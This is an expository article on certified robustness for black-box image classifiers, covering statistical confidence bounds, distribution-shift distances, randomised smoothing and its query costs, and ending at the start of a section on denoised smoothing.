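# Certified robustness and out-of-domain guarantees for black-box models

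## What a certificate for a black-box model states

In machine learning, a certificate is a proven bound on how a model behaves over a stated set of inputs or data distributions. An image classifier might come with a proof that no change smaller than a certain size alters the label it gives a photograph, or that its accuracy stays above 70% on any data close enough to its test data. Research on such proofs grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gives a different answer. Most early defences were heuristic, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certificate holds against every attack within its terms, including those not yet invented.

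Certification is harder when the user has only black-box access to a model, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see its weights, gradients or architecture. For example, a clinic might rent a classifier for photographs of skin lesions, sending each photograph through a web interface and receiving a label. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies this kind of user, who had no part in the training and has reason to check the product independently. One query shows whether the classifier labels a given example correctly, so the clinic can get a good estimate of accuracy from a modest labelled sample of its own patients. But that estimate does not cover slightly altered photographs or those taken with a new camera next year. Finding out whether even one photograph is vulnerable to small alterations may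 take many more queries.

### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. For certification the difference is mostly in what the user gets back:

- **Labels only.** The user sees the predicted class, or the generated text.
- **Scores.** The interface also returns a number for each class or, for a language model, log-probabilities for possible next tokens (the word fragments in which such models read and write).
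- **Weights and gradients.** The user holds the network itself and can compute how its outputs respond to any change in its inputs.

Access at the middle level varies in practice. Some providers return the top log-probabilities and, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), they cut the list off at different lengths. Papers also classify this access differently. Charnock and colleagues count log-probabilities as grey-box access, while Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, call a model a black box even where the loss they bound depends on its class probabilities. Most outside testers have little choice about their access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

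Someone who holds the weights can sometimes prove robustness outright. The standard technique, bound propagation, starts with an interval for each input coordinate and pushes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that computes $y = Wx + b$, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule

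$$l_y = W^+ l_x + W^- u_x + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u_x + W^- l_x + b,$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of the intervals, $W^+$ keeps the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ the negative ones. Both lines need $W$ and $b$. A user with labels or scores cannot take even the first step.

The resulting interval always contains the true output, but it may be far too wide. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example, two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes their sum and their difference, each of which lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these two results, the true answer is $2x_1$, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4 because it treats the two results as independent. This excess width accumulates with depth, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that the bounds often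 become vacuous on deep networks, meaning they are true but useless, like an error rate of at most 100%. Exact methods exist, but for networks built from the common ReLU unit (which replaces negative values by zero) the problem is NP-complete, so their worst-case running time is exponential.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual competition for such tools, in which every entrant received the networks as files, the largest with 138 million parameters. One entrant, SobolBox, ignored the architecture, sampled inputs and searched from there for extreme outputs. When it found no violation, it reported that the property held. This answer is "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description, because failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Black-box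 certificates avoid this problem either by bounding an average, which sampling can estimate, or by changing the model.

### One input or a whole distribution

The older form of guarantee concerns a single input. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to input $x$, and $B_r(x)$ for all inputs within distance $r$ of it. For images the distance is often the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A point certificate is a proof that

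$$f(\tilde x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \tilde x \in B_r(x).$$

The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the method can prove this. The claim covers every point in the ball, so a single exception would make it false. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats the certificate as a yes-or-no rule that is sound but not complete, meaning that a yes guarantees a stable label, while a no may mean only that the method could not prove stability.

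A stable label can still be wrong, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think users overlook this. A photograph that an attacker has already altered can be certified with a false label. They point out that a classifier that returns the same class for every input would be certified on all of them, yet be nearly worthless. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least $r$. Calculating it requires true labels, which the clinic has only for its test set, not for new patients.

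The other form concerns average performance after the data change. Let $P$ be the source, the distribution on which the clinic tested the model, and $Q$ the target, the one the model meets in use. Let $\ell$ be a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Weber and colleagues write the certificate as

$$\text{for every } Q \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(P,Q) \le \rho: \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le C(\rho, P).$$

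The set of all such $Q$ is the uncertainty set. The guarantee holds for every distribution in this set, but it concerns only the mean within each distribution. If $C$ is 20%, the certified accuracy is 80%. The model may still fail on every photograph from one camera, provided that camera supplies no more than a fifth of the photographs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a guarantee between these. An adversary may move each input anywhere within its ball, but the guarantee is only that, on average over inputs, at most a fraction α are approved when their prediction has flipped. This weaker guarantee needs far fewer runs of the model. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, a full certificate at radius 0.14 took 2,000 runs per image. Theirs took 51, with α at 5%, but certified 56% of images instead of 70%. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the user cares about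 the error rate of the whole service or about the result for an individual patient.

### Why the guarantees are statistical

The clinic has only a finite sample from $P$, so it cannot compute $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$ exactly from queries. Methods that add random noise to an input have the same problem, because the probability that the model answers "benign" under the noise is also an average over infinitely many inputs. A black-box certificate therefore usually has a confidence level $1-\delta$, meaning that the bound is true with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample. This adds a third quantifier, "most samples". If the user repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples, on average at most a share $\delta$ of the repetitions would yield a false bound.

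Two inequalities do most of the work. Hoeffding's applies to any loss between 0 and $M$. If $\hat L$ is the mean loss on $n$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \hat L + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

According to Ashtiani and colleagues, estimating ordinary error to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and as many queries, so halving the margin $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many examples.

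The Clopper–Pearson bound works only for yes-or-no outcomes and uses their exact binomial distribution. After $k$ errors in $n$ trials, the upper limit $p_U$ is the error rate at which a result this good or better would have probability exactly $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The upper bound $p_U$ on the error rate is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which statistical software can compute. When there are no errors ($k=0$), the bound simplifies to $p_U = 1-\delta^{1/n}$.

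If the clinic tests 100 random photographs, finds no error and sets $\delta$ at 0.05, Clopper–Pearson bounds the true error rate at $1 - 0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3.0%, and Hoeffding bounds it at 12.2%. One error in the hundred would raise the bounds to 4.7% and 13.2%. To get a 1% bound with no errors, the clinic needs 299 photographs with Clopper–Pearson and 14,979 with Hoeffding. Hoeffding's bound is much looser here because it allows for the most variable loss in its range, and the gap narrows as the error rate approaches one half. The Clopper–Pearson calculation also applies to noise. If 100 noisy copies of one photograph all come back "benign", the chance of "benign" under that noise is at least 97.0%, with 95% confidence.

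Both bounds need independent draws, and the failure probability applies to each bound separately. If a user issues 1,000 certificates at 95% confidence, up to 50 of them may be false on average. To make $n$ bounds hold together with probability $1-\delta$, one can compute each with failure probability $\delta/n$, as Zargarbashi and colleagues do in one version of their method.

### Kinds of shift, and how to measure them

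A confidence level accounts for bad luck in sampling from $P$. It does not account for distribution shift, the difference between $P$ and $Q$. Two special cases come up often. Under covariate shift only the frequencies of the inputs change, and the chance of each label given the input stays as it was:

$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x) \;\to\; q(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

Under label shift only the frequencies of the classes change, and each class looks the same as before:

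$$p(y)\,p(x\mid y) \;\to\; q(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

In Weber and colleagues' example, a driving system encounters the first kind when it goes from day to night. A clinic encounters the second kind when it starts to receive more melanomas that look the way melanomas usually do.

Papers do not all use "covariate shift" in the same sense. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean that each input changes but keeps its label. A darkened photograph of a harmless mole might then look identical to an ordinary photograph of a melanoma. That changes the chance of a label given the image, which the formula for covariate shift rules out. Conversely, more photographs of elderly patients could raise the share of melanomas, which the formula permits but the paper's definition does not.

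To say how far $Q$ lies from $P$ one needs a distance. For distributions over a finite list of outcomes $z$, total variation and Hellinger distance are

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_z |p(z)-q(z)|, \qquad H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_z \big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2}.$$

Both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. Total variation is also the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. The Wasserstein distance needs one more ingredient, a distance $d(z,z')$ between outcomes:

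$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{z,z'} \gamma(z,z')\,d(z,z').$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for turning $P$ into $Q$, and $\gamma(z,z')$ is the amount of probability that a plan moves from $z$ to $z'$. The minimum is the smallest average distance that any plan moves the probability. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the average size of the change across the data, whereas a point certificate limits the change to each input.

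The first row below shows the result for two outcomes, a bright photograph and a dark one, that are three units of brightness apart. Bright photographs make up 90% of the source and half of the target. In the other two rows, the source and target share no outcomes.

| Source | Target | Total variation | Hellinger | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% bright, 10% dark | 50% bright, 50% dark | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
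| All bright | All dark (3 units away) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All bright | All slightly dimmer (0.1 units away) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Total variation and Hellinger distance do not distinguish between the last two rows. Kumar and colleagues consider such measures unsuitable for out-of-distribution data, which they define as lying outside the support of the source distribution.

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change between source and target, including the event that a fixed classifier labels an example correctly. The classifier's accuracy can therefore fall by at most that distance. With 95% accuracy at the source and a distance of 0.4, accuracy at the target is at least 55%, whatever the model is. (Weber and colleagues prove a bound for Hellinger distance that also uses the variance of the loss.) A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee this, because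 every photograph may have changed slightly, and a model whose answers flip under tiny changes could get all of them wrong. Wasserstein certificates therefore need a limit on how fast the model's output can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Kumar and colleagues note that this constant becomes extremely large for deep networks, and computing it exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks even when the weights are known.

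### The base model and the wrapped model

Without access to the weights, one can add the smoothness from outside the model. A wrapped model is the base model, meaning the model as supplied, plus steps that make a certificate possible. Kumar and colleagues shift each input at random before it reaches the model, which makes average performance change slowly for any base model. Cohen and colleagues take the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, and their theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. A wrapper can also be a filter. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a rule that withholds an answer when a risk score passes a threshold, which the user sets on a calibration sample of examples set aside for that purpose.

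The certificate then applies only to the wrapped model. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a noise-removing network in front of commercial image services, and they say that this makes the new classifier robust, not the old pretrained one. If clinic staff send a photograph straight to the rented service, the guarantee does not apply, and a change to the photograph well within the certified radius may change the label. The clinic also has to measure the wrapped model's accuracy separately, since it is often lower than the service's.

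Some certificates cover the unmodified base model. The total variation argument and Weber and colleagues' bound both do, because they need only the model's losses on a sample from the source. Robustness to small perturbations is harder to certify without modifying the model. Ashtiani and colleagues found that a finite number of queries alone can establish it for some simple combinations of classifier and perturbation, but that no finite number is enough for others.

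## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee for a single image

Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input, such as a photograph, and takes the most common answer. This gives any classifier a certified radius for each input. A small, well-chosen change can flip the model's answer on the photograph itself, but it cannot change the vote much, because the noisy copies of the altered photograph have almost the same distribution as those of the original. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method in 2019 under the name PixelDP and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, though their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the votes can support, and later work mostly builds on their version.

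Write $f$ for the base model and $\varepsilon$ for the noise, which adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $d$ numbers that make up the image. The wrapped model is

$$g(x) = \text{the label } c \text{ with the largest } \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big).$$

The user needs only labels for this, so it works at the lowest level of access, as long as the interface accepts noisy images.

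### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues estimate $g(x)$ and certify a radius around $x$ in five steps:

1. The user fixes the noise level $\sigma$ and a failure probability $\delta$, which in their experiments is 0.001.
2. The user sends 100 noisy copies of the photograph to the model and notes the most common label, A. This is a guess at what $g$ returns.
3. The user sends $n$ fresh noisy copies, 100,000 in their experiments, and counts how many come back as A.
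4. From this count the user computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound $p_A$ on the true probability of A under the noise.
5. If $p_A$ exceeds one half, the user reports label A with the certified radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise the user abstains.

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Step 3 needs fresh copies because the label that won the first 100 votes may have won partly by luck, which would inflate its share among those same votes.

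If the procedure returns a label and a radius, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the wrapped model gives that label to every image within the radius. Someone who wants only the label can use a faster routine, which sends the model noisy copies of the image and answers only if the leading label beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this rule with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave A with barely more than half the votes. The routine will then usually abstain, even though $g$ still gives the same label.

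### Why the radius holds for any model

Suppose an attacker adds a change $v$, with $\ell_2$ norm $\lVert v\rVert$, to the photograph $x$. The user knows only that the base model $f$ returns A on a share of at least $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The proof therefore covers every function that fits this fact, and finds the lowest share of noisy copies of $x+v$ on which any such function could return A.

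Such a function has to return A on some region of image space that catches a share $p_A$ of the noise around $x$. To do the most damage, it should place this region where the noise around $x+v$ rarely lands. How good a point $z$ is for this purpose depends on the ratio of the two noise densities there:

$$\frac{\text{density at } z \text{ of noise around } x+v}{\text{density at } z \text{ of noise around } x} = \exp\!\left(\frac{v^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

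The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $v$ and grows with that distance. The worst function therefore returns A up to a flat boundary perpendicular to $v$, and another label beyond it. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

The rest is one-dimensional. Along the direction of $v$ the noise is an ordinary normal variable, so the boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ beyond $x$ for the region to catch exactly $p_A$. Moving the centre of the noise by $\lVert v\rVert$ towards the boundary leaves A with at least

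$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument, a rival label whose share was at most $p_B$ can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \lVert v\rVert/\sigma)$. A still wins as long as the first quantity exceeds the second, which holds whenever $\lVert v\rVert$ is smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Suppose the clinic's rented classifier calls a photograph "benign" on 90% of noisy copies when $\sigma = 0.25$. If an attacker changes the photograph by a norm of 0.25, the classifier will still call at least 61% of the noisy copies "benign". The guaranteed share falls to one half at a norm of 0.32, which is the certified radius.

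The five-step procedure sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$, as though all the other votes went to one class. The formula then reduces to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and the user needs to bound only one probability. This shortcut can certify a smaller radius than the full formula does. With 60% of the votes for A and 20% for the runner-up, the full formula gives 0.137 and the shortcut gives 0.063.

The proof uses no property of the network, because the worst case covers every possible function, including random ones. $R$ is also the largest radius the vote shares can guarantee, because for any larger change, the function with the flat boundary fits the same vote shares and gives a different answer. A linear classifier has such a boundary, and Cohen and colleagues show that its $R$ equals the true distance to the nearest change of label. A neural network may be stable well beyond $R$, but proving this requires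 more information than the vote shares.

Lecuyer and colleagues had reached their smaller radius through differential privacy, a theory about databases. An algorithm is differentially private if a change to one person's record barely alters the probabilities of its outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the translation: the image is the database, and images close to it in pixel norm are the neighbouring databases. Noise then guarantees, for some constants $a$ and $b$, that no probability at $x$ exceeds $e^a$ times the same probability at a neighbouring image, plus $b$. At the neighbouring image, label A keeps at least $e^{-a}(p_A - b)$ of the votes and a rival gets at most $e^a p_B + b$, so A wins whenever

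$$p_A > e^{2a} p_B + (1+e^a)\,b.$$

This is correct, but it reduces the relation between the two noise distributions to two constants, which makes the radius smaller. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces how Li and colleagues tightened the bound with another measure of divergence, Cohen and colleagues made it exact, and Salman and colleagues derived the same radius in 2019 from a Lipschitz property. Salman's group showed that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the base model. The gap between these values for A and its rival can therefore close at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$, which again gives $R$. Adding noise thus provides a limit on the rate of change, which is hard to compute for a network itself.

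### How many queries a radius takes

A finite number of votes can certify only a finite radius, even if the model returns A on every image. If all $n$ votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is $p_A = \delta^{1/n}$, and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\delta^{1/n})$. The table shows this radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9% confidence, along with the radii when some votes are not for A.

| Noisy queries | All votes agree | 99% agree | 80% agree |
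|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Raising the number of queries from 100 to 100,000 multiplies the best possible radius by about two and a half. Reaching a radius of 1.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. When the votes are split, extra queries soon stop helping, because the model itself then limits the radius. Most of the queries therefore go to photographs that the model already handles well, and a user who needs only a small radius can stop early.

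Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 queries took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. A clinic that certified one image for each of fifty patients a day would send about five million queries daily. The queries are independent, so splitting them across many machines would shorten the wait, but it would not reduce the total cost.

The user can also increase the radius by raising $\sigma$, since the radius is proportional to it. But more noise hides more of the image, so the model's votes become less certain and its accuracy falls. Cohen and colleagues' most accurate ImageNet classifier used $\sigma = 0.25$ and labelled 67% of photographs correctly, compared with 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

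### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

These radii are small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of norm 1.0 could alter one value by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by 8 levels each. On a standard ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical norm of 97, about a hundred times the largest radius in the table above.

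In 2019 randomised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, and no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports newer figures for a pipeline that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Noise-removing pipeline in Sun and colleagues (2025) |
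|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| 1.5 | not given | 34.8% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | not given |

The gain is large at small radii and modest at a radius of 2.0. It also depends on the details of the set-up. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a similar pipeline at the same noise level on 2,048 photographs and found a certified accuracy of 51.6% at radius 0.5, which is much closer to the 2019 result.

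Certificates computed from a model's weights do not yet outperform smoothing. At the smaller radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 56.1% for a smoothed network of standard design. The best weight-based result they cite is 41.2%, from a network with two billion parameters built to be verifiable. However, the weight-based certificate has no failure probability and needs only one run of the model.

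The newer figures in the table use two noise levels, $\sigma = 0.5$ for radii up to 1.5 and $\sigma = 1$ for 2.0. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and the 10,000 queries that Sun and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.6, so certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is zero. To avoid fixing one noise level for all images, they tried having a second smoothed model pick the level for each image. The certificate then holds only where this choice is provably constant, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the two failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, this took about 60% more time and gave good results at both small and large radii. On ImageNet it beat an earlier method of the same kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better than either at all of these radii.

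The more serious problem for a black-box user is that the theorem holds for any model but gives a useful radius only if the model can classify noisy images accurately. Ordinary training does not produce this ability, because natural photographs contain nothing like such noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports results for plain smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius zero was only 0.4% for a classifier trained without noise, compared with 56.5% for one trained with it. Someone who cannot retrain the model therefore has to remove the noise from the image before the model receives it.

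### High dimensions and other ways to measure a change

Security researchers often measure a change by its $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, instead of its $\ell_2$ norm. If an attacker changes all $d$ values by $t$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is $t$ but the $\ell_2$ norm is $t\sqrt d$. An $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ therefore guarantees only an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt d$. For ImageNet, $\sqrt d$ is 388, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.0013 per value, or a third of one brightness level. To cover a one-level change to every value, the clinic would need an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.52.

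One might hope that a different kind of noise would do better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a very broad class of noise it cannot. The general $\ell_p$ norm raises each change to the power $p$, adds them up and takes the $p$-th root, so $p=2$ is the usual length and $\ell_\infty$ is the limit for large $p$. Their theorem applies to any noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top two labels have probabilities $p_1 \ge 1/2$ and $p_2$, the largest $\ell_p$ radius that anyone can certify from these probabilities is at most

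$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2\; d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

For $p$ above 2 this shrinks as the dimension grows, and for $\ell_\infty$ it shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all the coordinates. An attacker who adds $t$ to each coordinate moves the sum by $td$, but the noise gives the sum a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$, because independent errors partly cancel. So a $t$ of around $\sigma/\sqrt d$ is enough to change the winning label. Some base models with the same vote shares behave like this one, so no valid certificate based only on those shares can guarantee a larger $\ell_\infty$ radius. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on $d$. With noise spread evenly over a cube, the radius shrinks faster, like $1/d$.

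The limit does not apply to the $\ell_2$ norm, since for $p = 2$ the factor containing $d$ equals 1. A bound by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), limits the $\ell_2$ radius to $5/\sqrt d$ times a typical norm of the noise. Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$ has a norm close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the bound is about $5\sigma$ in every dimension. This is compatible with the $3.8\sigma$ that 100,000 unanimous votes certify. The 2024 paper concludes that the radius diminishes with dimension, but this happens only if the user has to lower $\sigma$ as $d$ grows.

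Whether that is necessary depends on the data. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of the same picture tolerate more noise. If an image grows from 56 to 224 pixels a side, sixteen pixels replace each old one, and averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of four. The user can then quadruple $\sigma$ and the radius. The same visible change also has four times the norm, so the guarantee still covers the same visible changes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a contrasting example, in which a class occupies a bounded region of the input space. Noise of a fixed $\sigma$ lands outside that region more often as dimensions are added, and the largest certifiable radius falls.

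Choosing the noise level separately for each input makes dimension matter again, even for $\ell_2$. According to *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), two Gaussian clouds with different $\sigma$ become easier to tell apart as the dimension rises, but the proof relies on neighbouring clouds being hard to tell apart. This is why Sun and colleagues require a constant noise level throughout the certified ball. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found little work that tries to solve the general dimension problem. One proposal in that survey, double sampling, collects votes under a second noise distribution. The radius is already the best possible for one set of vote shares, so any improvement has to come from extra information of this sort.

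### Cheaper certificates

A fixed batch of 100,000 queries is wasteful when the first few thousand are enough to decide the result. But a user who keeps checking an ordinary confidence bound and stops when it looks good will be wrong too often. Voráček's 2024 method uses bounds that stay valid however often the user checks them, so it can stop early without weakening the guarantee. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, it took 24.9 seconds per photograph instead of 123.5, with nearly the same certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (45.6% against 45.4%). It still needs only labels from the model.

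Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, is faster, at 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691 on CIFAR-10 images. The method runs the network once on the clean image and computes the derivatives of the network's internal features with respect to the pixels. It uses these to approximate the distribution of the class scores under noise, assuming that the features respond linearly to the noise. It then replaces this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. Drawing 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution takes little compute, and the share of samples in which A comes out on top replaces the vote share in Cohen and colleagues' formula.

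The method is not black-box, because it needs the derivatives and the last layer's weights. It also seems to lose the guarantee. The confidence bound accounts for the sampling error in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the error of using that distribution in place of real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that this second error is small when the scores vary little under the noise, but they do not subtract it from the radius. Their results suggest that it can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 4.8% with actual voting and 83.4% with the Dirichlet version. The two figures cannot both describe the same majority vote. The theorem limits how fast real vote shares change as the image changes, but it does not limit the Dirichlet substitute, so these radii are better read as estimates.

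Zargarbashi and colleagues keep a proof, though only of their limit on average false approvals. Their test is simple: add noise to the photograph once, and approve the label if the model's score for it exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled photographs. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the quick test rarely approves a photograph that the full certificate rejected. How rarely depends on the radius $r$. To keep false approvals at or below a rate $\alpha$ under attack, the rate on the calibration photographs has to stay below

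$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.41% at radius 0.5 and 0.083% at radius 0.75. The method adds one false approval to the count as a precaution, so at radius 0.75 it would need about 1,200 calibration photographs before it could approve anything.

The quick test therefore saves runs mainly at small radii. For a smoothed ResNet-50, a common image network, certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5% at radius 0.14, and from 47.6% to 28.0% at radius 0.5. A user who does not want to lose certificates can run the full procedure whenever the quick test fails to certify an image. At radius 0.14, this reduced the average number of runs per photograph from 2,000 to 829.

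The quick test needs scores as well as labels. It also assumes that the calibration photographs come from the same distribution as the unaltered versions of future ones. The full certificate doesn't need this assumption, because it covers only one photograph and the images around it. If the clinic bought a new camera, every full certificate would still hold, but the 5% limit would no longer be guaranteed until the clinic recalibrated. The limit is also an average, so the rate can exceed 5% for a rare class, which in a skin clinic might be melanoma.

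### Stable, but not necessarily correct

Cullen and colleagues' warning that a certified label can be wrong also matters for security. For an untouched, correctly labelled photograph, the radius is a safe distance from adversarial examples, but if someone has already altered the photograph, the radius may instead measure how far it is from getting its correct label back. The user can't tell these cases apart, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives the user reliable information. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to drop other security measures.

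Certified accuracy avoids this objection on a benchmark because it counts only correct labels. If certified accuracy on the clinic's test set is 49% at radius 0.5, no attacker limited to changes of that size can push accuracy on those photographs below 49%. The figure also applies to new patients, up to sampling error, if they resemble the patients in the test set. But because it is an average, the clinic cannot use it to tell whether one new patient's certified label is correct.

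A large certified radius is some evidence that a label is correct. Zargarbashi and colleagues report the share of photographs that the smoothed ResNet-50 certified and the share that it certified with the correct label. Dividing the second by the first shows that 76% of the labels certified at radius zero were correct, compared with 87% at radius 0.5 and 90% at radius 0.75. About one in eight labels certified at radius 0.5 was therefore wrong. These figures are for unaltered test photographs, and an attacker could choose alterations for which a large radius is no longer evidence of a correct label.

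A certificate is informative when the possible change to an image has a known limit, though, so Cullen and colleagues go too far when they say that only a missing certificate is. Suppose the clinic receives a photograph with a certified radius of 0.5 and knows that nobody could have changed it by more than 0.3. The original then lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. The clinic still does not know whether someone tampered with the photograph or whether the label is right, but it knows, with the stated confidence, that any tampering did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker with a known limit, so the disagreement is about whether real attackers have one. Someone who controls the file can change it by any amount. The usual reason for assuming a limit is that a person would notice a larger change, but a slight rotation or shift looks harmless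 and can have a very large $\ell_2$ norm.

They also warn that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who can see the radius knows how far an attack has to go before it can succeed, and need not waste queries inside the ball. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The clinic could follow this advice with no downside by keeping the radius in its own records and returning only the label.

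## Adding a guarantee to services that can only be queried

Randomised smoothing gives a useful radius only if the model can classify noisy images. The company behind a commercial image service has little reason to train it for that, and its customers cannot retrain it. Denoised smoothing solves this by cleaning each noisy image before sending it to the service, and it keeps the full guarantee. SmoothLLM, a wrapper for chatbots, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the responses. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds only if attacks behave in a certain way.

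### Cleaning the image before the query

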